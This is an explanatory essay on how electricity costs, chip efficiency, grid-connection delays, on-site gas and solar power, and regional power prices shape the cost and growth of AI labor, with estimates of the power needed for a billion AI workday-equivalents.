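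The return that investors demand might even rise, because the fast growth Altman predicts would give them many other profitable things to build.

If hardware became very cheap, owners would also replace it more often, which would push electricity's share back down. If every cost except electricity had fallen tenfold, an old chip would be worth running for only about three years before a new one could undercut it, assuming efficiency kept improving by 40% a year. Writing off the equipment over three years instead of five lowers electricity's share from 43% to about a third.

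Owners could also run their chips more slowly. A chip at a lower voltage uses less energy per operation but does fewer operations per second, so doing the same work in the same time takes more chips. This would save money when chips are nearly free, but not when they cost many times as much as electricity.

Altman hopes AI will discover better algorithms and even new materials or devices for computing. Better algorithms would make AI labor cheaper without changing electricity's share. New devices that did far more work per joule would make electricity a much larger share of the cost only if they were also much cheaper per watt than today's chips.

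Convergence looks more likely if efficiency stops improving while manufacturing keeps getting cheaper. Chips would no longer become obsolete, factories would have years to refine one design, and rivals could catch up with the leader. If every cost except electricity fell to a tenth of its current level and equipment lasted ten years, electricity would make up 53% of the full cost. Whether efficiency could stall depends partly on physics.

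### How far chips are from the physical limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. A bit that could have been either 0 or 1 ends up in one known state, and because the laws of physics don't let that information simply vanish, it has to leave as disorder in the surroundings. The minimum depends only on temperature:

energy per erased bit = Boltzmann's constant × temperature × ln 2

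At room temperature this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An H100 at its most efficient uses 0.7 trillionths of a joule for a 16-bit operation, about 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But multiplying two numbers in ordinary circuits erases many intermediate bits, so the minimum for the whole operation is higher. If it erases a thousand bits, an illustrative figure, the gap is about 250,000-fold. Closing that gap would take about 37 years if chips became 40% more efficient each year. The electricity for a workday-equivalent in the middle case would then cost about a ten-thousandth of a cent, so Landauer's bound is too low to set a meaningful minimum price. In principle, reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could use even less energy than the bound.

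Silicon chips will run into practical limits much earlier. A transistor represents a bit as electric charge, and switching it takes energy proportional to the capacitance of the transistor and its wires times the square of the voltage. For decades engineers reduced this energy by making transistors smaller, which lowers their capacitance, and by lowering the voltage. Voltage reductions slowed in the mid-2000s because a transistor that works at a very low voltage doesn't switch off completely and leaks current. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs a voltage change of at least 60 millivolts to cut its current tenfold. Telling "off" reliably from "on" takes several such steps, plus some margin.

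Moving data is the other large use of energy. The IEA reports that memory access and the links between chips account for a growing share of AI's energy use. Engineers are trying to shorten the distance data travels by stacking memory on top of processors, but this makes the stack harder to cool. They are also trying to replace electrical links with optical ones. Optical links between racks are entering production, and optical links between individual chips should follow from around 2027 or 2028.

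Nobody knows exactly how much more energy-efficient silicon chips can become. If a hundredfold improvement remains, their efficiency could keep rising 40% a year until about 2040. A slowdown would probably be gradual, and software could keep reducing the energy used per task after it began. But software gains don't change electricity's share of the cost, so a slowdown in chip efficiency gains alone would be enough to start raising that share, provided hardware prices kept falling.

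### If AI labor gets cheaper, will it use more electricity?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheap steam power. People now make the same argument about AI. Whether efficiency raises or lowers total electricity use depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call price elasticity. Suppose AI labor becomes ten times cheaper because it needs a tenth of the electricity and chip time. With an elasticity of 0.7, people use five times as much AI labor and total electricity use halves. With an elasticity of 1.2, they use about 16 times as much and electricity use rises by almost 60%.

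The record so far fits the argument. Hausfather estimates that his eight weeks of agent use would have taken 950 kilowatt-hours on 2020 hardware instead of 170, but he sees no sign that efficiency gains are reducing AI's total energy use. Ostrovsky finds that larger models and growing demand have outweighed the savings. According to the IEA, electricity use in AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining gain, about 1.8-fold, came from better use of each chip, but companies still bought chips as fast as they could.

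But use may have risen for reasons other than falling cost, since AI also became much better at its work. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. Prices haven't fallen nearly that fast, so most of the growth must have other causes, such as more capable agents and new habits.

No one seems to have measured the price elasticity of AI use directly. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a workshop paper, adds AI computing to a long-range model of the American energy system. Varying the price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 changes AI's electricity use by no more than 5%, while varying how strongly demand grows with income moves it from 56% below the baseline to 146% above it by mid-century. However, the small effect of price may be weak evidence about the rebound, because those runs hold the energy needed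 per operation fixed and so don't test how people would respond if efficiency made AI labor ten times cheaper.

Earlier computing shows that rebound doesn't always cancel out efficiency gains. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton recounts that digital services grew in the 2010s without a matching rise in electricity demand, because companies moved work from inefficient machine rooms to large, well-run data centers. AI companies start out in such data centers, so they can't make the same saving.

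Demand can also hit limits unrelated to price, such as the time people have to ask questions and read the replies. The IEA calculates that ten billion chatbot queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use less than 1% of the electricity that data centers consume now, even at a high estimate of one watt-hour each. Agents loosen the limit on time because they can work for hours without anyone waiting, but someone still has to want the result and often has to check it.

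The rebound in demand matters less for the price of AI labor than for the climate or the grid. Doing ten times as much work takes ten times as many chips and ten times as much electricity, so each keeps the same share of the cost of a job unless the extra demand drives up the price of one of them. In 2026 demand pushed up the price of chips and memory, which made electricity a smaller share of the cost. Electricity's share would grow if power became scarce enough for its price to rise faster than the price of hardware.

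## Could a shortage of power limit AI labor even if power is cheap?

A shortage of power can limit AI labor for several years at a time, even if power is cheap. A data center that can get only half the power it needs can run only half its machines, and offering more per kilowatt-hour won't help until somebody builds a power line or a plant. In 2026, American developers often wait years for either. They also wait for memory and chips, so analysts disagree about whether power is what limits AI labor.

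### What it costs to wait for power

If the one-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's model is finished but has no power, its owner saves the annual electricity bill of $0.59 billion but still bears most of the other $7.9 billion in annual costs. Each missing kilowatt-hour saves 8 cents and leaves $1.12 worth of chips, buildings and other inputs idle. If AI labor sold at full cost, the owner would pay up to $1.20 for a kilowatt-hour. At the B200 rents of early December 2026, which were 4.4 times the full cost, the owner would pay up to about $5.30.

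Utilities charge far less than that, and *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) explains why. Regulators approve the charges for using the grid, and wholesale markets pay every power plant the running cost of the most expensive one needed at the time. Applying for a grid connection is nearly free, and grid operators handle requests in the order they arrive. A shortage of connections therefore lengthens the queue much more than it raises electricity rates.

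A data center owner who already has power pays the ordinary tariff and collects the scarcity rent, which customers pay in the price of compute. Some of that rent also goes to anyone who can sell an earlier start. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) describes speculators who ordered gas turbines without having a data center to use them. In the clearest public example, a buyer paid 16% more than the turbine's fixed price, or 46% more with all costs included, to take over somebody else's place in a manufacturer's order book.

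An operator that has already bought its chips can justify paying much more for electricity to get power a year sooner. Tripling the price of electricity would add $1.2 billion, or 14%, to the modeled site's yearly cost. A year without power would waste about $6.5 billion of spending on servers and networks, because chips go out of date whether or not they run. That is enough to cover the added cost of tripled electricity prices for more than five years.

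If power arrives a year late, an operator who hasn't bought the chips yet loses only that year's profit. At the revenue that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated in June 2026, a gigawatt of Blackwell chips would bring in about $24 billion a year, roughly $15 billion more than its full cost. Almost any electricity price would be worth paying to start earning that profit a year earlier. But if competition had already pushed rents down to full cost, the operator would lose no profit by waiting for cheap power. Operators will therefore pay heavily for speed only as long as they expect compute to stay scarce.

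Holbrook and colleagues make the same argument with bigger numbers. They estimate that a private power plant for a one-gigawatt data center costs about $5 billion and that a leading AI company can earn $100 billion a year from that gigawatt, so the plant pays for itself in about 20 days. The company would earn that much only if every chip were busy serving customers at high prices. Based on the rental figures instead, the plant would pay for itself in about four months, which is still quick for a power plant.

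### Why connections take years

Time to power is how long a new data center waits for a working electricity supply. A developer starts by asking the utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the new site attached, find the lines and transformers that would overload, and estimate the cost of strengthening them. The developer uses the estimate to decide whether to continue. If so, the engineers design the physical connection and quote a price for it. Once both sides sign an agreement, the utility orders the equipment and starts building.

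Many developers enter the queue without a customer, or apply in several places for one project. Works in Progress reports that developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000, though its figures are mostly for power plants, which go through a similar process. A withdrawal also delays projects further back in the queue, because engineers may have counted on the departing developer to pay for a new line and must then redo their studies. In October 2025, data centers with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were asking to connect to the main Texas grid, whose record demand from all customers was 85.9 gigawatts. Someone has to work out which of those data centers will be built, because most of them probably won't be.

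A signed agreement with a utility doesn't guarantee when the power will arrive. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, report that utilities promise a developer, say, 500 megawatts for 2027 and later delay delivery to 2029 because they can't get transformers or high-voltage breakers sooner. The utilities often pay no penalty for the delay.

The wait is even longer if the region is short of power plants as well as lines. Manufacturers now take three or four years to deliver gas turbines and the transformers that connect them to the grid, up from about 18 months. Ontiveros and colleagues looked at satellite images of construction sites and found too few gas plants under construction to add even 10 gigawatts a year to the American grid in 2026 and 2027.

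| What the developer waits for | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection for a power plant (median in 2023) | 55 months, up from under 20 in 2005 | Works in Progress |
| Gas turbine or its transformer | 3–4 years | Ontiveros and colleagues |
| New combined-cycle gas plant, from planning to operation | 4–6 years in some regions | Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Air permit for an on-site gas plant | A year or more, even in the fastest states | Holbrook and colleagues |

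Data centers can wait up to seven years for electricity in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS.

Developers who build their own power plant avoid the grid queue but need an air permit. Regulators calculate the plant's annual emissions as if it ran at full power all year. Most gas plants of this kind face a full review if they would emit more than 250 tons of any one pollutant. The review includes air-quality modeling and public comment, and can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a 250-megawatt plant emitting a tenth of a gram of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour would emit 241 tons a year. A gigawatt of the same machines would emit almost four times the threshold.

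Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico ran into this limit. In November 2025 its developer applied for two separate gas plants, each designed to stay just below 250 tons. State officials decided that caps so close to the threshold were unenforceable, and the public submitted more than 7,000 comments. The developer then replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 92% less nitrogen oxides. In August 2026 the state's Supreme Court halted the new permit process too. The gas pipeline is also late, and Holbrook and colleagues don't expect the plant to reach full power before the middle of 2028.

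### Is power the bottleneck?

CSIS argues that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing power. It reported in 2025 that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already owned, and that developers cared far more about getting power quickly than about its price. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI rented mobile gas generators in Memphis even though they cost much more to run than a large power plant. According to Works in Progress, the site could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid when it opened, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of turbines.

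Those who see power as the bottleneck disagree about whether the US lacks generating capacity or grid connections. Works in Progress says America has enough electricity but can't get it to the data centers, and *The AI Revolution's Power Problem* (S&P Global, 2026) also names grid connections as the main constraint. CSIS says the country has practically no spare capacity. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a grid built to meet peak demand has capacity to spare at most other times. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024, but that doesn't help a data center that also needs power on the hottest evening in August.

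The capacity available when American power demand peaks has barely grown. Power plants' combined maximum output rose by 172 gigawatts between 2010 and the time of the CSIS paper, but much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which may produce little at those times. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts only 13% of a solar farm's maximum output as reliable, compared with 78% for a gas plant and 95% for a nuclear plant. CSIS applied these percentages to the whole country and found that reliable capacity had stagnated and may have shrunk. Ontiveros and colleagues expect only about 15 gigawatts of reliable capacity to be added each year, compared with 21 gigawatts of new data centers in 2026 alone, and think the national reserve will run out by 2027.

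The research firm Gartner (2026) says a lack of available power now limits AI capacity. It forecasts that data centers worldwide will use 565 terawatt-hours (565 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2026 and more than 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2030, and that grids won't be able to supply all the data centers companies want to build. Yet it also expects the electricity used by AI servers to rise 84% in 2026. If power is the limit, it limits how fast AI can grow, but still allows fast growth.

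Epoch AI sees power as less of a constraint. Ostrovsky argues that American power generation stagnated because demand did, and that companies willing to pay for chips can probably pay for power too, since it costs so much less. He cites an xAI data center that got 140 megawatts running in 122 days. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 essay on why power is "less of a bottleneck than you think" and a September 2026 finding that the power capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

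Developers' willingness to pay high prices can't produce more turbines right away, but it does attract new suppliers. The number of manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data center power rose from 12 to 22 in a year, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and the Austrian engine maker INNIO expects to increase its output from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030. This growth supports Epoch AI's argument over three to five years. CSIS has the better case over one or two years, because a developer who needs power in 2027 has to find a grid connection or a generator that already exists.

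Comparing the chips companies have bought with the electricity AI uses is one way to test the claim that chips sit idle for lack of power. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full power, including cooling and other equipment. Suppose half of them were in place at the start of 2025, and that chips run at 71% of capacity on average, as in Epoch AI's cost model. They would have used about 140 terawatt-hours that year. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) reports the IEA's estimate that AI-focused data centers used 155 terawatt-hours in 2025.

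So most of the chips were probably running. The comparison is too rough to rule out a few gigawatts of idle chips, since AI-focused data centers also contain other equipment and some AI chips are in ordinary data centers. But it suggests that companies didn't buy far more chips than they could plug in.

### Private gas plants

On-site generation means building power plants at the data center. It is also called behind-the-meter generation because the electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, estimates that it costs 10 to 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 9 to 9.5 cents from the grid. For the modeled one-gigawatt site, the difference adds 1% to 6% to the full cost. Fuel cells can be running in 90 days, while the largest turbines take three to seven years, so developers often choose the equipment they can get soonest.

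A private plant also needs spare machines, because it has no grid to fall back on when one breaks down. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that developers have to build 30–70% more generating capacity than the data center needs. They can save money by accepting more interruptions, since losing 1% of a year's output costs far less than losing the whole year. The average American grid connection fails for about six hours a year, but Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's own AI data centers aim for only 99% availability, which allows 88 hours of outages, and have no backup generators.

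AI computing can also damage generators. At xAI's first Memphis site, power use jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft, so the company installed 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth out the demand. On a large grid, the spinning mass of hundreds of generators absorbs these jumps.

Estimates of how much on-site gas power AI will use differ widely. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States, and doubts that on-site plants will always be faster, since turbines are scarce too. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for AI data centers, including about 20 gigawatts ordered in the second quarter of 2026. Spare generators explain part of the gap. With 50% extra capacity, 75 gigawatts of generators would serve 50 gigawatts of data centers.

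That is still about twice the IEA's upper figure. The IEA made its forecast before most of the latest orders, while Holbrook and colleagues write for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this equipment to investors and others in the business. Orders can also fail to become power plants. Holbrook and colleagues expect only about 3 gigawatts of American data center computing to run on private power by the end of 2026. Building even that much has taken a lot of skilled labor, and the large combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, of whom the country has just 10,200.

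### Solar power and flexible demand

Solar panels need no fuel pipeline and have no exhaust for regulators to limit, but running a data center on them at night requires large batteries. The modeled one-gigawatt site draws about 0.8 gigawatts on average. If panels produce a quarter of their maximum output over the year, the site would need about 3.2 gigawatts of panels, plus about 13 gigawatt-hours of batteries to cover 16 hours without sun. Cloudy weeks would increase both the panels and the batteries needed.

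The best working example, in Nevada, is much smaller. Crusoe and Redwood Materials have run a data center there since June 2025 on 12 megawatts of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, about 0.5% of the storage a gigawatt site would need. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, with the grid as backup. Holbrook and colleagues point out that a site with no grid connection would also need extra machines to supply current during a short circuit, because batteries and solar panels deliver too little to trip ordinary circuit breakers reliably.

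For now, solar seems more useful alongside gas or the grid than as a replacement for them. It saves fuel during the day, and batteries cover sudden swings in power and short interruptions.

The cheapest source of extra power may be the grid's unused capacity. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the existing grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts if American data centers cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25% by partly shutting down when demand peaks. That cut equals about 22 hours a year at full shutdown. For the modeled site, with a full cost of $8.5 billion, the cut would waste about $21 million, far less than the billions a year's delay would waste.

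Surprisingly few data centers have signed up, given savings this large. Ostrovsky concedes that they would already be doing it if it were easy. Data center owners have promised their tenants steady service, and a grid operator has to be sure that the machines will power down when ordered. PJM wants such cuts to be part of the normal market rather than something its staff arrange by hand in emergencies. Ontiveros and colleagues think tens of gigawatts are available in principle but expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow adoption.

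Texas has gone furthest in connecting data centers that agree to limit their use of the grid. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, a 150-megawatt data center can connect at full size before the grid has been strengthened if it lets the operator cut its grid power to, say, 100 megawatts when lines are overloaded. A site with its own generators can instead agree to a permanent cap, such as running 1,000 megawatts of computers but never taking more than 100 from the grid. AI labor should suit these terms better than chatbots do, because an agent working overnight on a long job can stop for an hour without anyone noticing.

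### Chips, memory or power in late 2026

Several things were scarce at once in late 2026. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an October industry forum in the United States named power and the grid, slow construction, immature technology and funding as obstacles in addition to chips. *The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026) describes successive shortages of GPUs in 2023, memory in 2024 and 2025, ordinary processors in late 2025, hard disks in 2026 and now data center buildings, which it says cost $20 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was about $14 billion for everything except the computing hardware. A $5 billion private power plant would account for most of the difference, though the two estimates may not cover the same things.

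Prices give some idea of whether the shortage of power or memory is worse. If power were the only limit, companies wouldn't have bid memory prices up tenfold by early 2026 for chips they couldn't power. They are also paying 46% extra for early turbines, which suggests that memory isn't the only limit either. But the memory increase is larger in dollars. At ten times the old price, memory adds roughly $10 billion per gigawatt of data center, while paying 46% more for an entire private power plant would add $2.3 billion.

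By this measure, memory was the scarcer input in 2026. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) also reports that memory and chip-packaging shortages were limiting companies' access to GPUs and affecting cloud prices. However, the measure understates the scarcity of power. Most data centers get their electricity from the grid, and a place in the grid queue has no market price, so a company that waits four years for a connection pays no premium that would show up in these figures.

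There are also signs that chips are ready before the data centers meant to house them. Anthony (2026), in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*, reports that the chip company SambaNova is selling air-cooled systems for telephone company buildings and other existing sites because new AI data centers take too long to build. SambaNova benefits from saying this, but its pitch only works if existing sites have spare power and new data centers are late.

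Power could become the tightest limit in the United States from about 2028, unless engines, fuel cells and flexible connections fill the gap. The memory shortage could ease after 2027, but Ontiveros and colleagues expect the grid's reserve to be gone by then, and Holbrook and colleagues say turbine makers' order books are now full until after 2030.

### Electricity for a billion workdays

Suppose AI produced one billion workday-equivalents every working day, as much as a billion people working full time. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, many of whom do physical work, so a billion would be a very large part of the work within AI's reach. At 250 working days a year, and the three estimates of electricity per workday-equivalent from the token counts above, it would take:

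| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per workday-equivalent | 0.6 kWh | 3 kWh | 20 kWh |
| Electricity a year for one billion | 160 TWh | 750 TWh | 5,000 TWh |
| Share of world generation in 2025 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 16% |
| Compared with all AI-focused data centers in 2025 | 1 time | 5 times | 32 times |

The world generated about 31,800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Our World in Data. Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours, and the IEA expects that to reach about 950 in 2030. It expects use by AI-focused data centers to grow from 155 to 465 over the same period. In the low case, AI doing the work of a billion people would take about as much electricity as all AI used in 2025, including training. In the middle case, it would take more than the IEA expects AI-focused data centers to use in 2030, but less than it expects all data centers to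 use. In the high case, it would take more than five times the 2030 forecast for all data centers.

How fast AI could take over work depends on how quickly its electricity supply grows. In the IEA's forecast, which already allows for slow grid connections and scarce equipment, AI-focused data centers use an average of 62 terawatt-hours more each year. A faster pace of 200 terawatt-hours a year would equal about a quarter of the growth in world generation between 2024 and 2025. The American data centers that Ontiveros and colleagues expect in 2026 would use roughly 130 to 150 terawatt-hours a year, so a pace above the IEA's is quite possible. Our World in Data notes that some people consider the IEA's forecasts of AI demand too cautious.

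| New electricity each year | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 TWh: full-time workers' output added each year | 390 million | 83 million | 12 million |
| 62 TWh: years to reach one billion | 3 | 12 | 81 |
| 200 TWh: full-time workers' output added each year | 1.25 billion | 270 million | 40 million |
| 200 TWh: years to reach one billion | Under 1 | 4 | 25 |

These figures assume that all the new electricity goes to AI labor. If half goes to training, chatbots and video, AI takes over work half as fast.

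In the low case, electricity would hardly slow the replacement of human work, because companies would take longer to reorganize around AI than utilities would take to supply the power. In the middle case, the IEA's pace would still allow AI to add the output of 83 million workers a year, about half the American workforce, which is probably faster than employers could manage. Power would limit how fast AI replaces human work for decades only in the high case, which looks unlikely given Anthropic's accounts.

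Efficiency gains would speed things up by reducing the electricity needed. If chips keep doing 40% more work per joule each year, the high case falls from 5,000 terawatt-hours to about 930 after five years, once owners have replaced their old chips. Better software would lower it further. Harder work could increase the electricity needed. If a workday-equivalent took 140 million tokens instead of 12 million, the middle case would need 8,750 terawatt-hours, more than a quarter of the world's electricity generation.

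The power needed also depends on when the work happens. The middle case draws 86 gigawatts if the work is spread evenly over the year, but it would draw 375 gigawatts if all the work had to happen during eight-hour working days at the same time everywhere. The extra chips and connections would then sit idle for the rest of the year. Time zones and agents working overnight would reduce the peak.

Building the data centers would be a challenge even with unlimited power. In the middle case, a billion workday-equivalents a day would need about 106 gigawatts of computing equipment, which would cost $4.7 trillion at Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt. The IEA's figures put the largest technology companies on course to invest around $700 billion in 2026. At that rate, investing $4.7 trillion would take almost seven years, even if all of it went to AI labor. Adding enough power would take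 longer than that at the IEA's pace, but less time if supply grew by 200 terawatt-hours a year.

While power or chips are short, the available AI labor goes to the buyers who will pay the most. If the price of a workday-equivalent in the middle case went as far above its full cost as B200 rents did in early December 2026, it would rise from $3.50 to about $15. That is what a call-center agent in the Philippines earns in a day, and about 6% of the median American worker's daily pay. A shortage would protect low-paid workers first, while employers of well-paid office staff would still save money on any job AI could do.

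## Do power prices decide where AI work is done?

Power prices influence where companies build data centers, but they seldom decide it. In Epoch AI's cost model, raising the price of electricity from 5 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour raises the full cost by only 13%. Taxes, laws and the wait for a grid connection can easily matter more. Because a data center can serve customers on another continent, the people who lose work may be far from the machines.

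### What large users pay

The table applies large customers' power prices in eight places to the model's one-gigawatt site. It keeps all other costs the same and assumes $1.10 to the euro.

| Place | Price per kilowatt-hour | Period | Electricity bill per year | Full cost compared with Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia (cloud computing) | 4.8 cents | Current tariff | $0.34 billion | −1% |
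| Texas | 6.1 cents | 2024 | $0.43 billion | none |
| China (Inner Mongolia) | 8.7 cents | Early 2025 | $0.62 billion | +2% |
| Virginia | 9.0 cents | 2024 | $0.64 billion | +2% |
| India | About 11 cents | 2025 | $0.78 billion | +4% |
| Germany | 20.7 cents | Early 2025 | $1.47 billion | +12% |
| Ireland | 21.5 cents | Early 2025 | $1.52 billion | +13% |
| California | 21.5 cents | 2024 | $1.53 billion | +13% |

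The American prices are from EIA's *Average Price of Electricity to Ultimate Customers by End-Use Sector*. The German and Inner Mongolian prices are from *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026) by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, and the Irish price is from *Electricity & Gas Prices in Ireland* by SEAI, Ireland's energy agency. The Indian price is a rough estimate. IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage* puts EU prices for energy-intensive industry more than 50% above those in China and India, and ACER's EU average for large users is 15.1 euro cents, so India's price should be at most about 11 U.S. cents.

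The average US industrial electricity price rose from 8.13 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024 to 9.64 cents in August 2026, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). An increase of that size adds a little over 1% to the modeled site's full cost.

Texas's price advantage over Virginia may also be smaller than the table suggests, because utilities often class data centers as commercial customers. The EIA reports that commercial electricity sales in Virginia grew by nearly 30 terawatt-hours between 2019 and 2025, largely because of data centers. Commercial customers paid almost the same in both states in 2024, 8.55 cents per kilowatt-hour in Texas and 8.72 in Virginia. These averages include many shops and offices, and a large data center may pay less.

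Some European countries have cheap power too. In the second half of 2025, medium-sized businesses paid 7.48 euro cents per kilowatt-hour in Finland and 9.70 in Sweden, compared with 22.64 in Germany and 25.52 in Ireland, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus businesses pay second highest electricity rates in Europe* (2026). The Finnish price is about 8 U.S. cents, close to the American industrial average.

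The Saudi price is a subsidized rate for companies that spend a large enough share of their operating costs on electricity. Saudi Electricity Company's *Bills and Consumption* lists 18 halalas for cloud computing and 32 for large commercial customers. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reduces power tariff to boost cloud computing* (2021) converts the 18 halalas to 4.8 cents. *Request Electrical Tariff*, a service page of the Saudi communications regulator, CST, says a company must show that electricity makes up more than 20% of its operating costs to get this rate. An AI data center would not qualify if those costs included the chips, because electricity is only about 7% of the full cost. If servers and networks were excluded, electricity's share would rise to about 30% and the data center would qualify.

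Power prices are also less predictable in some places than in others. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reports that disruption in the Strait of Hormuz made liquefied natural gas more expensive in 2026. In the second quarter, spot electricity prices were more than 30% higher than a year earlier in the EU and Japan, but less than 10% higher in India and almost unchanged in the United States. The average EU wholesale price in 2025 was about 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a 30% rise adds roughly 3 cents, which would raise a European site's full cost by about 2%.

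Huang (2026), in *Power grids can't keep pace with AI data center boom*, reports that suppliers complain that most cost models count the electricity a data center uses but leave out the cost of power plants and grids. Those costs vary greatly between countries. The prices in the table include ordinary delivery charges, but not the extra cost to a developer who has to pay for a new power line or a private gas plant.

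### What a cheap site is worth

The modeled site's electricity bill would be about $1.1 billion a year higher in Ireland than in Texas, or $5.5 billion over five years. At the revenue Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated in June 2026, the site would earn that $5.5 billion above its full cost in less than five months. A developer who could open in Ireland half a year sooner would therefore do better there, despite paying more than three times as much for power.

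Cheap power would matter more if competition pushed the price of AI labor down to full cost. A Texas site would then break even while an Irish one lost money, so companies would build new data centers where power was cheap. The Irish site would probably still keep running, because its revenue of about $8.3 billion a year would be far more than the costs it could avoid by shutting down. Power prices therefore affect where companies build more than where they keep existing machines running.

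Taxes can matter more than the price of power. Epoch AI assumes that the owner pays no sales tax, because most American states exempt data center equipment. The servers and networks in its model cost roughly $27 billion. A 6% sales tax on them would be $1.6 billion, or about $390 million a year over the life of the equipment. Raising the price of power by 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour would add the same amount, and would almost double the bill in Texas.

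How busy the chips are matters even more. Nowicka (2026), in *From Chips to Grids*, a study of AI data centers in Europe, finds that clusters shared by many customers often use only 30–40% of their computing capacity. She expects most European clusters to be shared in this way. If two sites have the same yearly cost but one does half as much work, each of its jobs costs twice as much. No difference in power prices in the table changes the cost per job nearly as much.

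### Where companies build

Data centers use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, according to Our World in Data, and nearly half of American data center capacity is in five regional clusters. Power is cheaper elsewhere, so its price alone can't explain why companies chose Ireland and Virginia. Large Irish users pay some of the highest prices in the EU. Virginia's industrial price in 2024 was the fourteenth highest of the fifty states, while industrial power in New Mexico, Louisiana and Oklahoma cost less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

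Northern Virginia became a hub in the 1990s, when early internet companies exchanged traffic there and laid a lot of fiber. Later companies wanted to be close to those networks and to one another. But this history applies more to ordinary data centers than to AI. Ordinary data centers still use two thirds of the industry's electricity, and many predate the AI boom.

Recent AI projects give mixed evidence. Nowicka reports that the French company Mistral committed €1.2 billion to a cluster in Sweden, attracted by cheap, mostly low-carbon power. OpenAI paused a British project in April 2026, citing high electricity costs and regulatory uncertainty. It pulled back from an investment in Norway soon afterward, although Norway has some of Europe's cheapest hydropower. Companies' stated reasons are also weak evidence, because a developer seeking better terms from a government has a motive to complain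 about energy prices.

Grid connections are even harder to get in Europe's main markets than in much of the United States. New data centers in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin wait an average of seven to ten years, according to Nowicka, and up to 13 in the most congested places. A low electricity tariff is of little use to a developer who can't connect until the late 2030s. CSIS made much the same point about American developers.

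American states with many data centers tend to have cheap power. In *AI is not hiking your electricity bill*, the blogger murmurationstwo divided the states into five groups by the share of their electricity that data centers used in 2023. The group with the highest share, which includes Virginia, Texas, Nevada and Oregon, had the lowest household electricity prices. The blogger warns that this doesn't show that data centers lower prices, since developers pick states with cheap power.

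States with cheap power may attract developers for other reasons. They tend to have more available industrial capacity and fewer regulatory obstacles, which also help keep power cheap. A comparison of states can't distinguish a developer who moved to Texas for a quick permit from one who moved there for low power prices. Separating the two would require cases where power prices differed but permits, taxes and waiting times were the same.

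### Computing in one place, jobs in another

AI labor is easy to send over long distances. The 12 million tokens assumed for a workday-equivalent are roughly 50 megabytes of text, about as much data as a minute of high-definition video. Most of these tokens are text the model rereads, so a well-designed program might send much less.

Distance adds a short delay. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, and Dallas is about 8,300 kilometers from Frankfurt, so a round trip takes at least 83 milliseconds, and somewhat longer because cables don't run straight. Each call to the model takes one round trip. An agent session with a hundred calls, about as many as in Hausfather's typical session, would take around ten seconds longer if the model ran across the Atlantic.

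For some work, a delay of even a tenth of a second matters. In a spoken conversation, the delay adds to the time the model needs to start its answer, and people notice pauses of a few tenths of a second. A robot or car that has to react to an obstacle can't wait for a distant data center, so it needs its own computer.

Nowicka argues that clusters used mainly for inference must be close to users, often in regions with high power prices and crowded grids, while training can go wherever power is cheap. This argument is fair for live speech and video but weaker for agents, because a customer who has given an agent an hour's work won't notice where the machine is.

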